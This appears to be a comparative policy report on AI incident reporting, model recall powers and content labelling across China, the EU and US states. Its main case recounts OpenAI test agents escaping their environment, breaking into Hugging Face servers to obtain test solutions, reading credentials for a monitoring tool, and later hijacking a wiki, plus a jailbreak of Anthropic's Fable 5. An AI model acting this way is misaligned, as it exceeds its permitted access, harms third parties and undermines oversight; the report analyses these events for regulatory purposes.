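China's main reporting duty comes from the CAC's measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. They apply to companies that operate networks in China, whether or not AI is involved. A company must report an incident rated "relatively major" or worse, such as one that causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan or leaks the personal data of more than a million people.

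| Rules | Incident | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | Same |
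| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another public safety authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| China, cybersecurity measures | Relatively major incident or worse | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial CAC, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure |

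TC260's guide to AI emergencies, from September 2025, is more specific to AI but does not bind companies. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the guide sorts incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Companies should notify regulators of significant incidents, but the newsletter mentions no deadline.

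### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their usual refusals. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, according to OpenAI (2026). One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated.

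Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the damage described in the company's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets, such as credentials, in OpenAI's systems.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. It publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July and told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI says its own security team also noticed the unusual activity. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly identified its models as the cause.

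Brando Benifei, a European Parliament rapporteur for the AI Act, then complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public (Foo, 2026).

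The officials were in a better position to know, so Benifei was probably wrong about the AI Office. But Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and the officials may have meant only that OpenAI contacted them before its own post on 21 July. The Commission published nothing at the time, so Benifei and the public had no way to check.

### Under the AI Act

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office as a security incident. Lawyers and policy experts disagree about whether it had to.

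Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's research exemption probably exempts the attack from the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the model unreleased. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI already had reporting duties for that model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also consider the attack reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warn that future incidents may not be.

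GPT-5.6 Sol's release does not settle the matter, because OpenAI has said that the unreleased prototype was chiefly responsible. If the prototype had acted alone, the Commission would have had to rely on one of two less certain arguments. The first is that the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test once the model starts attacking real companies. The second is that internal use, including tests like these, counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that it "might", and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

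It is also unclear whether the harm was serious enough to meet the Act's definition. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is the most plausible category, but DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and a court might hesitate to treat copied code as damaged property. The code of practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which fits much better. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, so it would struggle to argue that a break-in on 41 servers fell outside that category. Meta has not signed and could rely on the Act's narrower list.

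Under the code, OpenAI had five days to report from when it learned that its models were involved. If it learned this on 16 July, the report was due by 21 July, the day of OpenAI's public statement. If it learned later, it had longer. No published account gives the date of the discovery or of the formal report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

One could also argue for an earlier date. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. An escape that has caused no serious harm is a near miss, and the AI Act does not mention near misses, as Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Under the code, a developer may have to reassess its safety framework or update its model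 report after a near miss, but it does not have to file an incident report. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the May escapes, even though they were a warning that could have prevented the attack.

The AI Office does not publish incident reports. The public learned of this one because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### Under the American state laws

Of the four positions, only California's includes an official finding on whether a report was due. The state emergency official who testified on 10 August said that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold.

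The official's reading is clearly right for the first three kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and no account suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. It is less clearly right for the fourth kind, deception of the developer. The secrets that the agents read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and the exception for tests would probably not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking rather than deception. However, Küsters writes that concealment was not the main problem. In parts of their written reasoning, the models appear to have recognised that their actions were illegitimate, but OpenAI had no practical way to find those passages among millions of others. OpenAI's failure to notice the misbehaviour does not necessarily mean that the models deceived it. The official's reading is therefore reasonable on the public evidence, though OpenAI's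 internal records could change that conclusion.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models under test. It defines a frontier model by training compute, not release, and requires an incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use. The prototype would count as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but OpenAI has not published how much compute it used. SB 53 thus avoids the EU's dispute over unreleased models, though it sets a much higher threshold for harm.

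If the attack had qualified as a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to report it. Hugging Face could have reported it too, since the law also lets members of the public report such incidents. Californians would still have had to wait for the state's anonymised annual summary.

Even if the RAISE Act had been in force, New York's shorter 72-hour deadline would have changed little, because the incident did not meet the definition. The same is true in Illinois.

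No federal law required a report. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, later demanded records on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported the demand on 15 October in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

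### If it had happened in China

Suppose a Chinese laboratory's AI agents had broken into a Chinese platform for sharing models. The CAC's measures would place the main reporting duty on the platform, because its network was attacked. If the incident was at least relatively major, the platform would have four hours to report it. It would not need to identify who was responsible by then, because companies can report the basic facts first and add the cause later. The dispute over models under test would not arise, because the measures apply to the damaged network regardless of what attacked it.

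It would still be unclear whether the attack was severe enough to report. No customer data was stolen, according to a summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), and neither company has published its losses. The attack would meet the severity threshold if investigating it and rebuilding the servers cost more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000).

The laboratory might have to report damage to its own network, since the agents broke into that too, but it is much less clear whether it would have to report what they did to someone else. The generative AI measures exempt research that the public cannot access. TC260's guide focuses on companies that provide AI services, and its examples of cyberattacks are attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model, rather than attacks by them. The CAC could therefore hear about a break-in within hours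 but wait much longer to learn that an AI agent had caused it. These rules would not require anyone to inform the public.

### The incidents that outsiders found

Two other cases suggest that OpenAI reads the EU's reporting duty narrowly. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI says the agents used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It says it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

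In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German-language wiki and exchanged messages on it. Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported this. Cornelißen and Hennis write that the Commission confirmed a report on 7 September, but Euractiv wrote 11 days later that there had been none. Hennis doubts that the takeover met the Act's definition but sees good reasons to report it anyway. Under the code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and OpenAI had just said that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

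Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover before OpenAI or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident does little to ensure prompt reporting if the developer is not watching closely. It may even reward poor monitoring, because noticing fewer incidents leaves a company with less to report.

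The Commission responded by sending formal questions to both companies and warning in September that it could withdraw models in extreme cases. OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster. By early December, no authority had found that OpenAI had broken a reporting rule.

### Whether shared definitions would help

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, already offers a common starting point. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, which covers testing. The OECD's monitor, which classifies news reports automatically, labelled the Hugging Face attack an incident, though its labels do not represent the views of member countries. The European Commission has said it wants its reporting rules for high-risk AI systems to align with the OECD's framework.

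If every regime adopted that definition and dropped exemptions for models under test, developers could no longer avoid a report by saying the model was a prototype. One report could also serve several regulators. But the AI Act's list of harms already resembles the OECD's, and is narrower mainly because of words such as "serious" and "irreversible". Governments would still have to agree on how much harm justifies a report. A low threshold could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports, while a high one would exclude cases like this.

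Regulators could avoid much of that problem by defining some incidents by what the model did. A developer would have to report any case in which its model entered someone else's systems without permission, even if no one could prove serious harm. This test would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI could have applied it within hours. It would not cover the escapes in late May unless regulators also required confidential reports of near misses. Developers would be more willing to file those reports if regulators promised not to punish them for what they disclosed, though the promise should not protect a company that ignored the same warning twice.

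A developer could fail to notice an incident even if the term were perfectly defined. Küsters suggests learning from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones. An investigator of AI incidents with access to a laboratory's records could establish when its staff first knew of a problem and whether they should have noticed it earlier. After the attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour, but a less cooperative company could have refused any outside assessment.

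## Who can delay, restrict or withdraw a model

Governments can try to keep a dangerous model off the market, or order a company to withdraw one it has already released. In China, a company can't open a chatbot to the public until the CAC has accepted its filing. In the EU, a company needs no permission to release a model, but the Commission can order it off the market later. The US federal government has no licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 its actions led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide and OpenAI to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6.

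| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| China | The CAC can decline a public service's filing | The CAC can fine or suspend the provider |
| EU | No approval needed | The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| US federal government | Voluntary testing for up to 30 days | Export controls |
| California, New York, Illinois | No safety approval needed | Penalties, but no power in the safety laws to recall a model |

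### Article 93 and the Commission's warning

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a model's provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can request that the provider meet its duties on documentation, copyright and training data. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have. The provider of a hosted model could do both by cutting off access in the EU.

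Only the clause on safeguards in Article 93 depends on an evaluation, so in principle the Commission could recall a model that it has never tested. This would be legally risky, because the Commission's measures must be proportionate and the company could challenge them in court. Article 93 also does not mention the safety duties in Article 55. If a provider skipped its adversarial tests, the Commission could fine it, but would apparently have to evaluate the model before using Article 93 to make the provider add safeguards.

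On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. According to Cornelißen, spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission already had this power, but had announced no such order by early December. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

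### Washington's interventions of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom it can choose together with officials. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so an unusual ability to help with pathogens would not bring a model into the review.

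On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

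The government did not publish the directive, but an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Its legal basis must therefore be partly inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

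According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying such a standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

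Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

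OpenAI agreed to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company opened the model series to only about 20 companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI had not planned to restrict access until the White House asked. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI confirms the request and objects to making such a process "the long-term default". CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, before the general release on 9 July.

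Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official was legally right, because the 2 June order is voluntary. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because the government had forced a competitor's models off the market about two weeks before OpenAI received it.

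### What China has enacted and what it has only discussed

The CAC's filing system controls what the Chinese public can use. In 2026, other officials considered which of the country's best models foreigners should be able to obtain.

Over the summer, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, relaying Reuters, says the export controls under discussion could cover both closed and open-weight models. According to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the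 talks also covered training data and chip designs. These accounts all describe closed meetings, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stressed at the time that officials had decided nothing.

The proposal to sort open-weight models into tiers came from Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, who presented it in May at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file it. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not open-source core technology relevant to national security. Cheung and Wang believe Beijing is moving in this direction, but in August they found the idea only among scholars and in state media.

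On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology asked for comments on a draft revision of their export catalogue. The current version, the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of others. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

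Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the draft export rules in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). Companies could not export models of any size trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, or agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. They would need a licence to export models trained on "important data" or agents above a certain level of performance. The draft's numerical criteria include 10²⁶ FLOP of compute (the figure that the American state laws use), two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models.

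People abroad could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API. The controls would apply when a company transferred the technology itself or deployed it on foreign servers. Open-source releases would get almost automatic licences, and technology that is already public would be exempt.

Companies meanwhile register under an interim procedure before they export. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The export controls were still a draft, although *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) presents the registrations as clearance under them. Foreigners were already using DeepSeek, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) points out, so registration was not a first permission to operate abroad.

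| Chinese measure | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment for public services | Binding |
| Export catalogue as revised in July 2025 | Binding |
| Registration before exporting AI technology | Interim procedure, in use |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Official draft, open for comment |
| Three tiers for open-source technology | A scholar's proposal |
| AI leaks as a national security offence | An idea reported from closed meetings |

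The Commerce Department's directive cut foreigners off from a hosted service, which Anthropic could monitor and switch off. Under the Chinese draft, the government would control transfers of the technology rather than access to hosted services, but it would readily license open releases, which are the hardest transfers to undo.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The company or the government could have kept the weights private during those 11 days, but nobody could recall them after publication.

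Cheung and Wang cite more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Hugging Face. If the Commission ordered Alibaba to recall a Qwen model, the company could delete its own files and stop offering the model in the EU, but other people's copies would remain. Article 93 therefore gives the Commission much more power over a hosted model such as Claude than over an open-weight one.

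An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing a model's weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale. The United States has that power but already has better models. This is a reasonable answer to worries about a rival government, but it is less reassuring about organised criminals, who can rent hardware. The weights will also still be available when hardware is cheaper.

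Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and other leading models, so officials must have judged the danger tolerable so far. They may also expect new dangers to appear first in American models, which people in Silicon Valley estimate are about six months ahead. An analysis by the American and British governments partly supports this view. It rated recent Chinese models well below the best American ones at hacking, but it also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive operations.

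### What clearance and suspension have cost

Supporters of China's system say that review before launch need not take long. Hogue-Spears notes in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the generative AI rules took effect. This shows that a well-prepared company could get through quickly, but not how long clearance normally takes, because the 16 days are counted from the start of the rules, not from Baidu's application. Baidu is also one of China's largest technology companies, with more staff for such work than a start-up.

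*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, compared with the CAC's count of 302 services a year earlier. A regulator that accepts roughly 400 filings in a year is clearly not stopping the industry. But the figure includes only completed filings, and the regulator might have kept hundreds of other applicants waiting. The tests for these filings also mostly covered what chatbots say, and tests of what agents can do could take much longer.

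Yuyuan Tantian reported the October registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax as complete six days after the draft appeared, so they took at most six days. China can therefore process a registration quickly, but a registration takes much less work than a full safety review.

Anthropic described the American suspension as the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Hogue-Spears writes that it stopped companies' working processes overnight. Henna Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Regnier said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, Euronews reported. According to The Decoder, Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, warned that a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage Europe's economy.

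Graylin and Rosenwasser think the lasting harm is a loss of trust. The day after the directive, Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. A Japanese laboratory promoted its model as free of export-control risk. Competitors clearly saw an opportunity, but their advertising does not show that customers switched providers.

The same article reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, to a majority in 2026. The suspension can explain little of this, because the rise began in late 2024 and the directive came less than three weeks before the article. The article was published on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, when it was too early to tell whether customers had left for good.

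The benefits are just as hard to measure. Anthropic closed the gap that Amazon had found, but says it gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government could have settled the matter by publishing its evidence. Axios described the additional tests on GPT-5.6 but did not mention that they uncovered any flaws.

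### The case for approval before release

The best argument for prior approval is that some releases are irreversible. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen and its weights have been published, a regulator that waits for proof of harm will act too late. A government reviewer, unlike the developer, also loses no sales by asking for another week of tests.

Even for hosted models, a delay before launch can do less damage than a suspension afterwards. General users waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its limited release. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 19 days and was far more disruptive, because customers had already started to build on the model.

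A published procedure would also be fairer than a letter sent without warning. Hogue-Spears calls China's requirements intrusive but notes that companies can plan for them. After its own suspension, Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The case against it

Delaying a model can also cause harm. OpenAI complained that the limited preview kept its best tools from the people who defend computer systems. Attackers who already have another capable model can keep looking for flaws while defenders wait for a better one. The harm would grow if reviews regularly took months, and a regulator would have a reason to move slowly if it could be blamed for approving a dangerous model but not for delaying a safe one.

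Reviewers also need a standard that a good model can meet. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and the industry has no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Without such a scale, officials could find a reason to block almost any model, or treat one company more harshly than another. Just Security reports that some observers suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. No public evidence proves that it did, but targeting is hard to rule out when the order is unpublished.

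A check at release can also miss dangers that arise when a developer uses a model internally. GPT-5.6 Sol went through the government's additional tests, yet in July it took part in the attack on Hugging Face during an internal test for which OpenAI had reduced its refusals. Checks of the public version's safeguards would therefore have revealed little about the danger. Lawmakers could require approval for internal use too, but officials would then have to supervise research as well as products.

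An American veto over model releases would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights that Americans could download. A veto is therefore most useful against the first model with a dangerous new ability.

These arguments favour a narrow power over a general licence. Requiring approval is easiest to justify before a company publishes the weights of a model that is more capable in a dangerous area than those already available. For most hosted models, early testing and a clear power to suspend a model could provide much of the same protection with less delay. Current rules do not follow this pattern. China reviews public chatbots but would license open releases almost automatically, and neither the EU nor the United States requires safety approval before a company publishes weights.

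### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The CAC could show how quickly it handles applications by publishing the dates each was submitted and decided, and the number it returned. If small companies as well as Baidu typically waited two or three weeks, that would weaken the claim that prior approval must slow an industry down, whereas waits of six months would support it.

Whether approval makes models safer depends on what government testers find that developers have missed. CAISI could report how many serious flaws it discovered before each release and how long the developer took to repair them. Anthropic has proposed four criteria that could help to rate jailbreaks:

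- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

A compulsory review would be worth some delay if testers regularly found flaws that scored high on all four criteria. But if most flaws resembled Anthropic's description of the one in Amazon's report, voluntary testing and quick repairs would probably be enough.

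Anthropic could use its customer records to assess how the June suspension affected trust, by comparing how many foreign and American customers reduced their use in the following months and how many had returned by the autumn. Foreign customers had more reason to fear another cut-off, so a larger and lasting fall in use among them would be good evidence that the directive itself caused the fall.

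## Labels on AI-generated content

Most documents in these regimes go to regulators, experts or business customers. Labels are for the people who see a picture, video or text, and show that AI made or changed it. China has required such labels since 1 September 2025. Labelling rules in the EU and California both began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they leave much more content unlabelled than China's do.

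### Visible notices and hidden marks

A visible notice can be a line of text in the corner of a picture or a spoken warning at the start of a recording. Anyone can understand it without special software, but cropping the picture or cutting the first seconds of the recording removes it.

A machine-readable mark is hidden from the viewer and has to be found by software. The simplest kind is metadata, descriptive information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. A generator can write its name, the date and a reference number there. It can also sign the metadata cryptographically, so that anyone who checks the signature will notice if the file has been changed. C2PA, an open industry standard, works this way.

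Signed metadata is reliable while it stays attached to a file, but it is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and Mondaq, summarising a draft of the EU's code on labelling, notes that copying, reformatting or re-uploading content can also remove it. Under the draft, providers were therefore expected to add a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector can recognise. Developers design watermarks to survive compression, resizing and changes of format, but heavier editing or running the image through another AI model can still weaken them.

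A provider can also store a fingerprint of each output, a short code calculated from the content, and check suspicious files against its records. This works even if everything except the content has been stripped from the file, but only someone with access to those records can check.

Text is the hardest to mark because it has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each word and nudges the model towards one half, the favoured words. Human writing will contain about 50% favoured words. If the model's writing contains 70%, a 200-word passage would have 140, and the chance of a human text reaching that number is below one in ten million. A 20-word passage would have 14, which a human text would reach about 6% of the time. Rewriting also makes detection less reliable. If someone replaces half of the 200 words with their own, the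 expected number of favoured words falls to 120, which about 0.3% of human texts would reach. A platform that used this cut-off on a million human texts would wrongly flag nearly 3,000.

Each method fails in different circumstances, so some companies combine them. 高 reports that OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, and has extended them to audio.

### One video in China

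Suppose a small production company uses an online AI service to make a 30-second video in which a real mayor appears to announce that the town's tap water is unsafe. The company posts the video on large social media platforms in China, the EU and California.

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which build on the older deep-synthesis rules, require an AI service to label each video it generates in two ways. The service must put a conspicuous notice on the opening screen or around the player, and it must write an "implicit label" into the metadata with the service's name or code and a reference number for the video. The measures encourage a watermark but don't require one. If users can download the video, the file must also contain the visible notice.

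The production company may want a clean copy, for instance to edit into a longer film. The service can supply one if its user agreement makes clear that the customer is now responsible for labelling. The service must also keep the relevant logs for at least six months. When the production company posts the video, it must declare that the video is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function.

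The platform must then check for itself, and what it tells viewers depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The video is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the uploader declares AI use | The video may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The video is suspected of being AI-generated |

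In each case the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. Companies must also submit these materials when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment.

The measures apply to text as well as pictures, sound and video, and contain no exception for satire, art or editor-reviewed articles. They forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. They set no fines, so regulators have to punish violations under other laws.

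The CAC released the measures in March 2025 together with a national standard on labelling methods, GB 45438-2025, according to Inside Privacy (2025). The labelling standard is mandatory, unlike the standard for testing chatbots, which is only recommended. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that mandatory standards have almost the same authority as law.

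### The same video in the EU

When a production company uses an AI service to make a video, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives each of them a duty. The AI service, as the provider, must put a machine-readable mark on the video, as it must on images, audio and text. The production company, as the deployer, must tell viewers if the video is a deepfake. Article 50 does not require the social media platform that carries the video to look for the mark or add a notice.

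The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as a deepfake. William Fry, an Irish law firm, lists four criteria, all of which must be met. The content must noticeably resemble its subject; the subject must be something that exists or plausibly could; the subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event; and the content must be capable of appearing authentic or truthful to the audience the deployer could reasonably expect. The mayor's announcement meets all four criteria.

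The production company can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the label without technical tools. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says an AI-generated picture in an advertisement is a deepfake if it could mislead customers about a product's appearance, but a picture of the real product against an AI-generated background isn't one, provided it doesn't mislead them about the product.

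Satire and art are subject to a lighter disclosure duty, but they aren't fully exempt. If the mayor's speech were an obvious comedy sketch, the company would still have to disclose the deepfake, but could do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, perhaps in the opening titles. According to Mondaq, the work must "evidently" be artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar, so an ambiguous one doesn't qualify for the lighter duty. This limit is sensible because a fraudster could otherwise claim afterwards that any fake was a joke.

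Deployers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception applies only to text. A newspaper could publish an AI-drafted article about the water supply without a label after an editor had checked it, but it would still have to label a deepfake video that the editor had approved.

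The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who made the same video for fun would probably have no duty to label it, though the provider would still have to mark it.

### The EU's code and grace period

A code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models, gives these duties more detail. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). Its first section is for providers and its second is for deployers. According to the law firm PLMJ, the marking methods include digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, supplemented by fingerprints and logs.

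Signatories must also preserve existing marks. If a user uploads a marked picture and asks an AI system to alter it, the system should keep the picture's metadata where this is technically feasible and the metadata follows an open standard. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, adds that signatories must prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata.

Signing is voluntary and brings the same legal benefit as signing the other code. According to the European Commission, the main difference is that authorities in different member states may each assess the methods of a company that doesn't sign.

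Providers had until 2 December 2026 to start marking content from systems that were already on the market on 2 August. Newer systems had to comply from their first day. Deployers had no grace period, so for four months a company could have to label a deepfake visibly even though the service that made it did not yet have to mark it. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the maximum fines are the same as those for general-purpose models.

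Enforcement may be uneven, because national authorities supervise most of the AI systems outside the AI Office's remit. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing.

### The same video in California

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. Legislators originally set it to take effect on 1 January 2026 but later delayed it to 2 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The original version was in force for less than two months. On 30 September, Governor Newsom signed a rewrite, SB 1000, which took effect immediately.

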